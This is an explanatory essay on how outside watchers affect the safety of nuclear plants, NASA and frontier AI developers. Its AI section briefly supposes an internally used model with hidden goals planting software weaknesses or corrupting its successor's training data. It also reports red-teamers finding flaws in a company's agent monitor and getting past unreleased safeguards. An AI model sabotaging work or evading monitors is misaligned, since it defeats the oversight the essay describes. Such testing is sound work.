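# Public Scrutiny and the Reliability of Hazardous Organizations, from Nuclear Plants to AI Developers

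## Who watches a hazardous organization from outside?

Public scrutiny of a hazardous organization, such as a nuclear plant, airline or chemical works, comes from people who neither work for it nor regulate it. Some industrial safety researchers think this scrutiny helps explain why a few such organizations go for years with almost no serious failures. They argue that an organization in which nothing goes wrong drifts towards complacency, because each quiet year makes its precautions look more wasteful. Outsiders who can embarrass, delay or sue the organization give it a reason to stay careful.

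The sociologist Diane Vaughan documented this drift in *NASA Cultures* (2006), part of a history volume from the US space agency, by comparing the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Before Challenger, engineers had repeatedly found erosion in the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Before Columbia, foam breaking off the fuel tank had been damaging the shuttle's heat shield since the first flight in 1981. The design specifications permitted neither. Each time, engineers examined the damage, calculated that the design could tolerate more, and carried on, and each acceptance set a precedent for the next. When a clean flight followed a bad one, they believed they had fixed the problem. When damage kept recurring, they came to see it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

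Vaughan's account also poses a problem for the argument about watchers, because NASA had powerful ones. She holds that the White House and Congress gave the agency too little money for its ambitions, and that meeting the launch schedule helped secure each year's funding. Outside attention can push an organization to produce more as well as to take more care, so much of its effect depends on what the watchers ask for.

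### High-reliability organizations

A high-reliability organization runs a hazardous technology at high capacity with very few serious failures, because society will not tolerate failure. The term comes from field research that began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. Karlene Roberts, a founder of this research, lists its first three subjects in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* as the US air traffic control system, the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California.

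The words "at high capacity" are an important part of the meaning. Air traffic controllers have to keep thousands of flights moving, and an aircraft carrier's crew has to launch and land jets on a crowded ship, sometimes very quickly, so neither can prevent accidents by stopping flights. Roberts reproduces a list of criteria by her colleague Gene Rochlin. By those criteria, such an organization cannot easily trade a little safety for a little more output, and it counts as a failure if either one declines.

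Most organizations learn largely by trial and error. A reactor crew cannot rely on this, for fear that "the first error will be the last trial", in the phrase on Rochlin's list. Serious accidents are also too rare to teach much. A plant that has never had one has no accident record to study, and its clean history is little evidence of how close it has come. Hazardous organizations therefore have to learn from near misses, simulations and other people's disasters. The political scientist Todd La Porte, another of the Berkeley founders and a contributor to the same NASA volume, adds that they reward staff for reporting errors, including their own. All of this takes money and effort every day, and the benefit is accidents that do not happen. La Porte concludes that such habits are difficult to sustain without reinforcement from outside, which is the role of watchers in the theory.

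Roberts concedes that researchers have never settled on one definition of a high-reliability organization, and that most studies start by choosing organizations that someone already believes are reliable, or thinks should be. Rochlin's last criterion is a bigger problem for anyone studying scrutiny, because it requires that outsiders notice and criticize any decline in service or safety almost at once. Scrutiny is therefore partly built into the definition, so finding many watchers around high-reliability organizations does not show that the watching made them reliable.

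Some scholars doubt that anyone can run certain technologies safely for long. *High reliability organizations*, an essay on the blog Understanding Society, describes how the sociologist Charles Perrow blamed the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on the system rather than its operators. The plant's processes interacted in complex ways and were tightly coupled, so trouble in one part spread quickly to the next and operators struggled to follow it. If Perrow is right, more vigilant neighbours would do little to prevent accidents of this type unless they got the plant closed.

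### Watchers and regulators

La Porte uses the word "watchers" broadly. His examples include congressional committees, citizen groups, local governments, land-use advocates, pilots who depend on air traffic control, and former employees. They also include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, and other agencies with the power to punish. Because the term covers so many groups, it is unclear which of them matter when he writes that an abundance of external watchers "seems crucial" to reliability. A plant might take care only because it fears the NRC's inspectors, and the citizen groups might add nothing.

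A regulator is a public body with legal power to license, inspect or punish an organization. An outside watcher is a person or group that monitors an organization without belonging to it or having regulatory power over it. Outside watchers nearly always have to work through others, such as judges, regulators, a publication's readers or voters. Four kinds of outside watcher matter most here.

Licensing intervenors have the most formal position. They are people or groups that join a licensing case as parties and can raise objections and present evidence. The NRC's *Public Involvement in Hearings*, which the agency last reviewed in February 2026, explains how to become one. A petitioner ordinarily has 60 days from the official notice to file. The petition must show standing, an interest that the decision could affect, and include at least one contention, a specific objection for a licensing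 board to decide. The petitioner must support the contention with facts or expert opinion, cite the supporting documents, and show a genuine dispute with the applicant on a point that is within the scope of the case and could change its outcome. A general fear of nuclear power is not enough. Once the board admits the contention, the intervenor can participate fully in the hearing on it. People who are not parties can only make a statement, and they need the presiding officer's permission to do so.

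Part of intervenors' power has come from the time hearings add to licensing. Under the older rules, evidentiary hearings generally began only after the NRC's staff had finished reviewing the application, according to the NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), which proposed new rules in March. The NRC issued the final rule in October. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that hearings had often taken years and will now start as soon as practicable after a contention is admitted. The NRC's target is about six months for the simplest cases and about a year for most others.

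The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the rule preserves public participation, and it does not change the standards for obtaining a licence. It probably still weakens intervenors, because a long hearing was itself a burden they could impose on an applicant. The March proposal was explicitly meant to stop parties from delaying certain licences simply by filing a new contention. It also called for petitioners to put more of their case into the first filing, which is hard for a volunteer group with no engineers on its staff.

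Local communities rarely have a comparable legal role, unless they become intervenors themselves. But residents near a plant notice smoke, noise, lorries and sirens, and some of them work there or are married to people who do. They also have a reason to keep watching after everyone else has lost interest, because they would be among the first to suffer in an accident. They can exert influence through complaints, town meetings and local elections. Roberts describes Diablo Canyon as enmeshed in local community politics as well as in the affairs of its owner and a state regulator. However, residents cannot inspect the control room, and many dangerous faults cannot be detected from outside the plant.

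Journalists have no special right of entry. They depend on public records, court files and, above all, insiders willing to talk. By publishing what they learn, they can turn a problem known to a small group of engineers into one the chief executive has to answer for. But the company can decline to comment, and reporters cannot make it repair anything.

Legislators have the most formal power of the four. A committee of the US Congress can summon witnesses and demand documents by subpoena, a legal order that carries penalties for refusal. Legislators can also rewrite the law or cut a public agency's budget. But a committee cannot by itself grant a licence or order a particular valve replaced. It also has many other responsibilities, and, as NASA's history suggests, it may want launches to continue as much as it wants them to be safe.

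| Watcher | What it can see | What it can do | What it cannot compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing intervenor | The application and the evidence in the case | Argue its contentions before a licensing board; sometimes delay a licence | An answer to anything outside its admitted contentions |
| Local community | Smoke, noise, traffic, drills, talk among workers | Complain, organize, press local officials, petition to intervene | Entry to the site or sight of internal records |
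| Journalist | Public records, leaked documents, what sources say | Publish | An interview, a company's private files or a repair |
| Legislator | Testimony and documents, by subpoena if a committee has that power | Hold hearings, change laws, set public budgets | A specific repair or licensing decision, without new law |

These powers are more effective together. A resident's complaint can lead a reporter to write a story, and the story can give a committee reason to demand documents that neither the resident nor the reporter could obtain.

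### Frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. When a developer releases a model to customers or the public, it usually publishes a system card, a report describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Internal deployment is the developer's own use of a model inside the company, whether or not the model is later released. Reporters and legislators watch these companies, as they watch nuclear utilities, and academic researchers test the products on sale. Some outside specialists have more access by agreement, including METR, a non-profit organization that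 evaluates AI models, and government testing institutes in Britain and the United States. There is no counterpart to the licensing intervenor, because American law does not require a licence to train or release a model, so there is no hearing to join.

Outsiders cannot see much of the important work inside AI companies. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes companies using their own models to write code, generate training data and conduct AI research. A model used this way that had hidden faults or goals of its own could plant weaknesses in software or corrupt the data that trains its successor. Companies may also use less restricted models internally than the ones they sell. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) gives the example of "helpful-only" versions, built to comply with any request.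 Outsiders know something about internal use because developers choose to tell them. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that its staff had widely used a model called Mythos Preview while it was still in development, and that it had made them four times as productive on average.

Laws have only begun to address AI systems used inside the companies that develop them. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what information about internal deployments companies must disclose or make public. Whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment at all is still an open question, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Under one American federal proposal, officials could request a company's code, data and models. But *Internal Deployment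 Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that they would first have to know which company to investigate, and a system used only internally gives them no signal.

Access is a separate problem from secrecy, since a company can keep its work confidential and still let qualified outsiders examine it, as AI developers sometimes do. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The British and American institutes found ways around unreleased safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies used the results to strengthen them. These are good results for outside scrutiny, but the companies had invited it. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and public products, and that developers who give more access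 can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They argue for creating an AI auditing profession, and several of them work for organizations that test models, so they have some interest in the conclusion. Still, a nuclear intervenor is in a different position, because once a board has admitted a contention, the utility does not get to decide whether the intervenor may present evidence on it.

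Outsiders may also struggle to keep up with an AI developer. A reactor changes little from year to year, but an AI developer keeps changing the model, the software around it and the uses it permits. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading "within days or weeks". The NRC's quickest hearings will take about six months under the new rule, and an inquiry into an AI model at that pace might well finish after the developer had altered or replaced the model. Brundage and colleagues propose automated monitoring for the parts of a company that change quickly and periodic deep reviews for slower-changing matters such as governance and safety culture. Outsiders who work slowly, such as reporters and committees, have a better chance of keeping up with those slower-changing matters.

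## What did high-reliability research find about outside watchers?

The Berkeley researchers found fairly good evidence that a regulator with its own staff on site influenced one well-run nuclear plant. They found much less evidence about citizen groups and the press, although La Porte's theory gives both an important role.

### The theory

Outside pressure was part of the idea of a high-reliability organization from the start. In *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, the sociologist Mathilde Bourrier (2011) recalls that the Berkeley group defined these organizations mainly by their dealings with the institutions around them, rather than by the danger of their work alone. Bourrier adds that the group never counted NASA as a high-reliability organization, so the two shuttle losses do not contradict the theory.

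La Porte later turned the idea into a list of conditions. In his chapter of *NASA Cultures*, he argues that a reliable organization needs outside watchers and people whose job is to deal with them, and that it must give the watchers credible, current information about its performance. He calls the liaison work "boundary spanning". For example, the US military permanently stations liaison officers at air traffic control centres, and nuclear engineering officers on aircraft carriers report problems to naval headquarters in Washington as well as to their captain.

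He expects watchers to matter mostly through budgets and rules. When watchers are aggressive and well informed, executives and regulators are more likely to accept the expense of safety work as legitimate, and the organization is more likely to tolerate intrusive measures such as random drug tests.

La Porte and Keller extended the argument to hazards that outlast the people who create them. Nuclear waste stays dangerous for centuries, so a manager who stores it badly may be long dead before it harms anyone, and holding individuals to account does not work well. La Porte and Keller argued that the public needs institutional constancy instead, meaning that an institution keeps its commitments, in their original spirit, over many generations of staff. That takes both the will and the means, such as money to pass on technical knowledge and the ability to detect failures early.

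La Porte thinks institutions would struggle to sustain that will on their own, because there is little patience in American politics for benefits that arrive a generation later. He therefore wants "vigorous external reinforcement" from regulators and from what he calls public watching groups. He says the institution should formally involve these groups and make sure they have the resources to keep making demands, especially if a new generation of leaders begins to waver. Ideally, laws and formal agreements would secure these arrangements, and foundations or other non-governmental sources would fund the groups. Independent funding would reduce the risk that a group hesitates to criticize an institution that pays it.

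La Porte acknowledges that the Berkeley cases are not a systematic sample and that existing research offers almost nothing useful on how to increase institutional constancy. In his discussion of watchers, he cites only one of the group's own field studies, the one at Diablo Canyon.

### The Diablo Canyon study

*Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement* (La Porte and Thomas, 1993) describes what the researchers saw at the plant, which belonged to the utility Pacific Gas and Electric. They gained nearly complete access in autumn 1989. Over the next six months they spent more than 100 person-days observing the plant, at all hours, and interviewed more than 100 people. They watched shift changes, managers' meetings and reviews of possible rule violations. The senior researchers passed the training needed to enter secure areas without an escort.

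The Diablo Canyon plant set itself stricter standards than the NRC required. The team had not planned to study regulation, but they included it because the plant's response surprised them. Earlier research had led them to expect that a company would resist the rules, win over the regulator or do the minimum. About 125 people at the plant, more than a tenth of its regular workforce, worked in units that checked safety and quality. These units reported to different levels of management, which made it harder for any one manager to hide bad news, and some competed to find mistakes first. The plant also convened about 130 technical groups a year to work out why things had gone wrong.

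A senior radiation protection manager told the researchers how he dealt with NRC inspectors, who he thought arrived expecting a cover-up. He would write a list of the plant's four or five most serious problems, give it to the inspectors, and invite them to check whether he was right and whether the plant's solutions were working.

The NRC's system of penalties made this candour sensible. The agency kept two resident inspectors at the plant and occasionally sent in teams of specialists. That was intense scrutiny compared with other industries, where each federal workplace safety inspector had to cover at least 1,500 sites. But at busy times about 2,000 people worked at Diablo Canyon, and an NRC official described the odds as "2 against 2000". The residents could not expect to find most violations themselves, so the senior resident insisted that the plant report its own violations.

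When the plant reported a problem itself, the NRC might fine it or might simply review its plan to fix it. The penalty could be far heavier if the NRC found the problem on its own. In one such case, the NRC found a small error in an appendix to an engineering drawing that the plant had filed seven years earlier. It imposed a substantial fine and made the plant review all its engineering drawings for similar mistakes.

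Residents could also cost the company money without fining it, by refusing to let a reactor restart after a shutdown. Each of the two reactors earned $2.4 million a day, so managers thought hard before ignoring even a mild hint that a resident would feel more comfortable with some change. La Porte and Thomas estimate that the staff who checked safety and quality cost about $100,000 a position. If that is a yearly figure, the two reactors earned enough in less than three days to pay for all 125 of them for a year.

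Employees at all levels grudgingly said that the NRC's presence led them to do things they might not otherwise have done, which is the study's most direct evidence that being watched changed behaviour. They also respected technically skilled inspectors more, which is discouraging for any outside group without engineers.

La Porte and Thomas warn, however, that fear of the regulator does not explain everything. The NRC's resident inspectors seldom used their strongest powers, and the plant's engineers took pride in being better than the NRC at finding faults. To account for this mix of motives, La Porte and Thomas sort companies by how strong the regulator's powers are and by what the company thinks of the regulator's approach to safety.

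| | Regulator's powers are weak | Regulator's powers are strong |
|---|---|---|
| Company thinks the rules are too severe | It evades them or tries to win over the regulator | It resists |
| Company thinks it can match or improve on the rules | It complies willingly | It adopts stricter standards of its own |

Diablo Canyon belongs in the bottom right of the table. The scheme implies that a strong regulator will meet resistance unless the company also has its own professional standards. This is plausible, but only one plant illustrates the most favourable outcome.

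### Citizens and the press

La Porte and Thomas attribute most of the outside influence to the resident inspectors and some to the state utility commission. They mention journalists, local governments and citizen groups only in a footnote, as a strong informal presence, and do not connect them with anything Diablo Canyon did. The decade of controversy before the plant opened may have shaped its habits, but the researchers arrived too late to observe that.

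Citizens may have had an indirect effect. La Porte and Thomas list political support for the regulator among the things that strengthen its powers, and an active public can help supply that support. But the researchers worked mainly inside the plant, so they had little chance to learn why the NRC was as strong as it was.

The arrangement at Diablo Canyon also depended on powers that citizens and journalists do not have, such as an inspector's ability to respond to the manager's list with a lighter penalty. A reporter who received the list would have strong reason to publish it.

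The utility commission's influence is harder to interpret. La Porte and Thomas credit it with encouraging high standards, but the measure they describe in most detail rewarded output. A new agreement let the company keep the revenue it earned by running the plant above 58% of capacity, and the plant was averaging about 90%. This gave managers a good reason to avoid shutdowns, whether by careful maintenance or by ignoring warnings. Managers also cut refuelling shutdowns from about 90 days to about 70 at one reactor and then to 58 at the other. The researchers did not find that this made the plant less safe.

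The researchers say Diablo Canyon was not representative of the 110 reactors then operating in the United States. It was a record-setting plant with a wealthy owner, and until shortly before the study its engineers could get money for almost any improvement they could justify technically. The researchers also studied a fossil-fuel power station run by the same company and found far fewer units checking its work. But a fossil-fuel station is both less dangerous and less closely watched than a nuclear plant, so the comparison cannot show whether the watching or the danger made Diablo Canyon so careful.

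### A plutonium facility with few public watchers

La Porte's later work at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico offers a somewhat better comparison. He spent about a year, on and off, at its plutonium facility, which was preparing to rebuild components for nuclear weapons. *Institutional Strain and Precarious Values in Meeting Future Nuclear Challenges* (La Porte, 1998) assesses how far the division running the facility met his conditions for high reliability. He drew on interviews with more than 110 people at the laboratory, the University of California (which oversaw it), and the US Department of Energy.

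La Porte found that local and regional groups paid little or no attention to weapons production, although some opposed the laboratory's programmes in general. The university and the department paid attention, but it was mostly punitive.

The division's internal habits were reasonably good. Its staff were highly competent, its managers stressed safety, and its groups readily helped one another after a contamination incident in 1997. It was weaker at learning from mistakes. It offered no clear rewards for finding potential failures, and staff expected to be punished if they admitted their own errors.

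These findings count against any claim that an organization without public watchers must be careless. La Porte makes a narrower claim, that good habits are unlikely to last without outside reinforcement, and a one-year visit cannot test that. The weakness in error reporting does not clearly support him, because it has a simpler explanation than the absence of citizen groups. The NRC went easier on Diablo Canyon when the plant reported its own problems, whereas people at Los Alamos expected to suffer for reporting theirs. How the official overseers treated an honest report may have mattered more than how many outsiders were watching. La Porte calls his ratings subjective and asks readers to treat them as hypotheses.

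### The dispute with normal accident theory

Perrow's normal accident theory holds that accidents are inevitable in technologies that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a 1993 book on the safety of nuclear weapons, the political scientist Scott Sagan contrasted it with the Berkeley group's work. He called Perrow's theory pessimistic and theirs optimistic. The dispute that followed was mostly about whether organizations can prevent such accidents, but several objections also weaken the case for outside watchers.

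According to Bourrier, Perrow suspected that the Berkeley researchers had become too close to the organizations they studied to judge them objectively. Some details of the Diablo Canyon study support that worry. The plant suggested when the visits should begin, and the story of the list is a manager's flattering account of his own behaviour. But the researchers also spoke to NRC staff, and Perrow commented on an earlier draft. Bourrier points out that Perrow and Sagan relied on documents, often written after something had gone wrong, while the Berkeley group watched people at work on ordinary days.

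Sagan's book describes alarming near misses with American nuclear weapons. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, a 2009 critique of both theories, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues observe that readers could take these stories as evidence of luck or of robust defences. They also note that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. That record is a problem for La Porte's claim about watchers, since the public saw very little of how the military handled the weapons. But the near misses make the record a poor example of reliability.

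La Porte replied to his critics in 1994 that his group's theory and Perrow's were not rivals. He presented his group's work as a follow-up to Perrow's, but Perrow rejected that description. La Porte's group, at Berkeley, had set out to study organizations with fewer accidents than Perrow's theory predicted. Studying such organizations is reasonable, but it does not establish that outside watchers were the reason they had fewer accidents.

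Leveson and colleagues identify the main obstacle to showing that outside watchers make organizations more reliable. Studying only organizations with good safety records cannot show which of their features, if any, produced those records, because organizations with bad records may have had the same features. A fair test would include closely watched organizations that failed and little-watched ones that succeeded.

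Engineering, rather than outside scrutiny, may explain some of the good records. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers kept the parts of the system from interfering with one another. The designers divided the airspace into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. By this account, the pilots and politicians who watch over air traffic control deserve credit for its safety only if they pressed for such designs.

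Leveson and colleagues also object that the theory is based on organizations with unusually stable technologies. Air traffic control had changed little in 30 years, and the Berkeley researchers themselves described the organizations they studied as having nearly full technical knowledge of what they were doing. Practices that work there may not transfer to competitive industries that depend on innovation. Frontier AI development is an extreme example of such an industry, so even a firm finding about Diablo Canyon might not apply to it.

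Their last major objection is that high-reliability theory confuses reliability with safety. A chemical plant can reliably meet its production targets while poisoning the people around it. The charge is a little unfair to La Porte, who treats production and safety as separate goals that an organization must balance. But the example suggests a clear purpose for outside watchers, because the plant's managers and customers might be satisfied while its neighbours would have the strongest reason to object.

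### Management versions of the theory

As the theory spread to businesses and hospitals, it largely left out conditions outside the organization. One influential later version came from the organizational theorist Karl Weick, who had joined the Berkeley researchers early on, according to Roberts. In 1999 Weick and his co-authors proposed five hallmarks of a high-reliability organization, all of which describe how people behave inside it. As Leveson and colleagues list them, members are preoccupied with failure, reluctant to simplify, sensitive to operations, committed to resilience and willing to defer to experience.

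Bourrier says the term also became a marketing label, because organizations worried about their public image wanted others to describe them as highly reliable. The Berkeley group had offered its list of characteristics as a starting point for research, but people came to treat it as a set of minimum requirements, and one publication in 2000 presented it as a four-step model of quality management.

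The watchers were most likely left out because the new audience consisted of managers. A manager can change how staff train and report errors, but cannot easily create a demanding public, and few would pay for advice on attracting more critics. Even people who run a hazardous operation may have little to do with outsiders. At Los Alamos, La Porte found that the laboratory's central offices were mainly responsible for dealing with external groups, while the plutonium division concentrated on its internal work. The Berkeley group may have made the omission easier by declining to give recommendations, which left others to choose the parts of its research they found useful.

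La Porte doubted that leaders would take on the expensive work of institutional constancy unless outsiders demanded it. If the theory leaves out outside watchers, it relies on managers to do this work voluntarily.

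## How could being watched make an organization safer?

Outside watchers could make an organization safer by finding faults its staff missed, or by giving its managers and regulators reasons to behave differently. La Porte's theory relies mainly on changing behaviour. Either way, watchers achieve little if they know only what the organization chooses to tell them.

### Detecting faults

Outsiders are sometimes better placed than officials to see what is going wrong. In *Responsive Regulation*, a book on how governments should police business, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) imagine a nursing home that promises an inspector it will stop serving cold food. The inspector comes back once a year, but the residents eat there every day, so they will know first whether the home has kept its promise.

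Several watchers can notice faults that one would miss, provided they have separate sources of information. Suppose three watchers each have a 20% chance of noticing a fault, independently of the others. The chance that all three miss it is 0.8³, or about 51%, so the chance that at least one notices it is about 49%. With ten such watchers, that chance would be about 89%.

Now suppose all three rely on the same company disclosure, which has a 20% chance of revealing the fault. If the disclosure leaves the fault out, nobody finds it, so the chance of detection stays near 20% whether there are three readers or ten. Most real watchers fall between these cases. A reporter with a source in the control room and an engineer reading the licence application have partly separate information, so together they are more likely to find a fault than two engineers reading the same application.

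A watcher also has to recognize the fault and tell someone who can fix it. Diablo Canyon's neighbours would never have found the mistake that remained in the appendix to an engineering drawing for seven years, and most would not have understood it if they had.

### Deterring neglect

The prospect of exposure can make a company more careful even if outsiders never find anything. A company that cares only about money will pay for a precaution if it costs less than the loss the company expects to avoid. Exposure adds to that loss, so the company pays when

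*C* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* + (*q*₀ − *q*₁) × *F*

Here *C* is the yearly cost of the precaution, *L* is what an accident would cost the company, and *F* is the cost of a public scandal, including fines, lost customers and delayed permits. The chance of an accident in a year is *p*₀ without the precaution and *p*₁ with it. The chance of a scandal is *q*₀ without the precaution and *q*₁ with it.

Suppose a precaution costs $2 million a year and halves the annual chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. It saves the company an expected $500,000 a year, so an unwatched company would not buy it. Suppose also that a scandal would cost $5 million, and that outsiders never accuse a company that has taken the precaution. One watcher with a 20% chance of noticing the neglect raises the precaution's expected savings by $1 million, to $1.5 million, which is still less than it costs.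 Three such watchers, working independently, have a 49% chance that at least one will notice, which raises the expected savings to about $2.9 million and makes the precaution worth buying. The company breaks even when the chance of exposure is 30%.

Watchers do not deter neglect if they criticize careful and careless companies equally often, because *q*₀ and *q*₁ are then the same and the second term is zero. A company can also reduce *q*₀ by hiding its neglect, which may be cheaper than correcting it. *L* covers only the company's own losses, which may be far smaller than the public's if an accident would bankrupt the company. This is one reason the public might want more care than the company would choose.

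Companies do not always calculate this way. La Porte and Thomas cite a study of Virginia, where companies obeyed pollution rules even though violations were unlikely to be caught and the penalties were low. The study attributed this to subsidies for equipment, concern for the companies' image and a general dislike of risking violations. Ayres and Braithwaite add that many violations come from ignorance or incompetence. The threat of exposure cannot deter violations that nobody chose to commit, though exposure may help a company learn from them.

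### Having to give reasons

Managers who must explain a decision to a sceptical outsider may find its weaknesses while preparing the explanation. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that bad arguments are more likely to be challenged when a third party joins the discussion. Their example is an environmental problem with two coherent plans, ABCD and WXYZ. Campaigners like A and B, the industry likes Y and Z, and politicians who hear from each side separately may settle on ABYZ, which is incoherent. If the two sides had to explain their preferences to each other, they might quickly agree to avoid it.

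*Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes how the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires an American government agency to announce that it intends to write a rule, invite comments and expose its draft to public criticism. Private companies seldom have to do anything similar before making a safety decision. Such a process helps only if the decision is still open and the outsiders know enough to ask awkward questions.

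Having organizations explain themselves can also weaken oversight. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a study of the agency that ran the American wage and price freeze of 1971. Applicants who presented their case in person were twice as likely to get an accommodating response as those who wrote in. Officials who met applicants found it harder to ignore their problems. If only the company gets such meetings, the regulator will hear a great deal about the cost of precautions and little about the people those precautions protect. Psychologists' experiments on accountability also suggest that having to justify themselves can make people think defensively.

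### Strengthening safety staff

Outside pressure can help people inside the organization who already want it to spend more on safety. A safety manager can usually justify that spending only by pointing to accidents that have not happened, but a credible outside threat gives the manager a cost to show the budget committee.

La Porte and Thomas find support for this in a study of several regulatory agencies by Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan. When enforcement became tougher, larger companies hired specialists to keep them out of trouble. These specialists gradually gained authority over other managers, and some cited the threat of even tougher enforcement when asking for expensive pollution equipment. At Diablo Canyon, the managers responsible for compliance had gained enough influence to help shape the whole company's outlook.

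This depends on the company having safety staff whom senior managers will listen to. Pressure can also undermine those staff. Bardach and Kagan suggest that once they are in place, legalistic enforcement may defeat its own purpose, particularly if they think the regulator isn't interested in their views. The evidence is also about regulators, so a citizen group would need a comparable threat, such as a lawsuit or a delayed licence, to have the same effect on a budget meeting.

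### Fire alarms and regulators

Outsiders have a reason to watch the regulator as well as the company, because a regulator can come to serve the interests of the industry it is supposed to control. This is called regulatory capture. In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein proposed that agencies go through a life cycle, losing political support and expert staff until they depend on the industry and defend it. La Porte and Thomas note that Bernstein admitted six years later that the evidence for this was still missing. Later scholars thought capture was most likely in older agencies that oversee a single industry. The NRC also oversees a single industry, but La Porte and Thomas thought it less vulnerable because it was fairly new and many of its staff favoured strict protection.

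Companies can capture regulators without bribing them. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that many regulators want a quiet working life, since confronting companies is unpleasant and creates extra work. This might make them as lenient as corrupt regulators.

Legislators can correct a lenient agency, but first they have to find out that it is lenient. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways they can do this. In police-patrol oversight, legislators examine an agency's work whether or not anyone has complained. In fire-alarm oversight, they wait for affected people to report a problem. As Bawn summarizes their conclusion in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (1994), Congress may still control agencies it seems to neglect, because interest groups will complain if an agency misbehaves,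 and the expectation of complaints deters some misbehaviour.

This takes legislators little effort, and they can also make alarms easier to raise. Lupia and McCubbins point to laws, including the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, that let a wide range of people challenge an agency in court.

However, fire alarms work only if outsiders can see that something is wrong. Lupia and McCubbins assume in their mathematical model that the person raising the alarm already understands what the agency's decision will do. That is reasonable if the agency has let a factory pollute a river, because anglers will notice the dead fish. It is much less reasonable if an inspector has overlooked a cracked pipe inside a reactor, where the first sign visible from outside might be an accident. Fire alarms therefore suit frequent, visible harms, while rare disasters with hidden causes need patrols or rules that force the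 organization to disclose early signs of trouble.

Legislators also have to decide whether to believe an alarm, since the people raising it usually want something. Lupia and McCubbins identify four things that can make a report informative:

- Liars face a penalty, such as losing their access to legislators.
- Someone has taken a costly action, which suggests that the issue matters to them.
- The person reporting probably wants the same outcome as the legislator.
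- Another source may check the report.

In their model, the expected penalty for a lie is the penalty for being caught multiplied by the chance that someone verifies the claim. If exposure would cost a group the equivalent of $100,000 and the chance of verification is 30%, the group expects to lose $30,000 by lying, so it will lie only for a larger gain. Bawn doubts that shared preferences will often help in regulatory disputes, because interest groups usually hold more extreme positions than Congress or the agency. Legislators may do better to listen to rival groups that have good reason to expose each other's exaggerations.

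Even a true and credible alarm achieves nothing if nobody responds. Hall and Miler (2008) observed that political scientists knew far less about why individual legislators intervene than about the procedures that allow them to. More recent work is fairly encouraging. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin 2023) finds that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* finds that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on agencies, although Congress is poorly designed to hold them.

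*A Theory of Strategic Oversight* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1995) uses a formal model to show that a group can win concessions from an agency just by threatening to raise the alarm. The public benefits only if the group asks for something the public needs.

### Tripartism

Tripartism is Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal to give a public interest group a direct part in regulation, so that it does not have to wait for legislators. The group would get all the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations with the company, and the same right to sue or prosecute as the regulator. It could be a trade union for workplace safety, or it might even be an association of car rental companies for car quality.

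The political scientist John Scholz devised a game in which a company must reduce its sulphur pollution. The company can comply with the purpose of the rules or evade them. The regulator can be flexible, overlooking technical violations, or strict, insisting on every rule. The table gives the pollution removed and the company's costs in a year.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
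| Company complies | 100 tons removed; company pays $2m | 125 tons removed; company pays $4m |
| Company evades | 50 tons removed; company pays $1m | 75 tons removed; company pays $3m |

If they play only once, the company saves $1 million by evading and the regulator removes 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the other does. They therefore end up in the bottom-right cell, with 75 tons removed for $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons for $2 million.

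When the two sides deal with each other repeatedly, each can cooperate until the other cheats, then retaliate, and forgive once the other cooperates again. With these figures, a company that starts cheating saves $1 million in the first year and pays an extra $1 million in every later year of hostility. Cooperation can therefore last if each side gives next year's result at least half the weight of this year's.

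The conditions that help regulators and companies cooperate also make regulatory capture easier. A study of 96 Australian regulators, co-written by Braithwaite, found that agencies relied less on prosecution when they oversaw few companies in one industry, when their inspectors kept meeting the same companies, and when many inspectors had worked in the industry. Such familiarity makes promises easier to trust, but it also makes favours and bribes easier to arrange. Agencies often respond by rotating their inspectors, which disrupts honest relationships as well as corrupt ones.

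#### How capture changes the game

Ayres and Braithwaite represent capture by a number, α, the weight the regulator gives to the company's interests. It ranges from 0, where the regulator ignores those interests, to 1, where the regulator considers nothing else.

Suppose the public values 25 tons of sulphur removal at $1 million. Each side's outcomes then run from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If the company evades and the regulator is flexible, the regulator scores 1 and the company scores 4. A partly captured regulator, which gives the company's score a weight of α, values this outcome at (1 − α) × 1 + α × 4, or 1 + 3α. If the regulator is strict with the evading company instead, both score 2. The regulator will therefore tolerate evasion once α is above one third.

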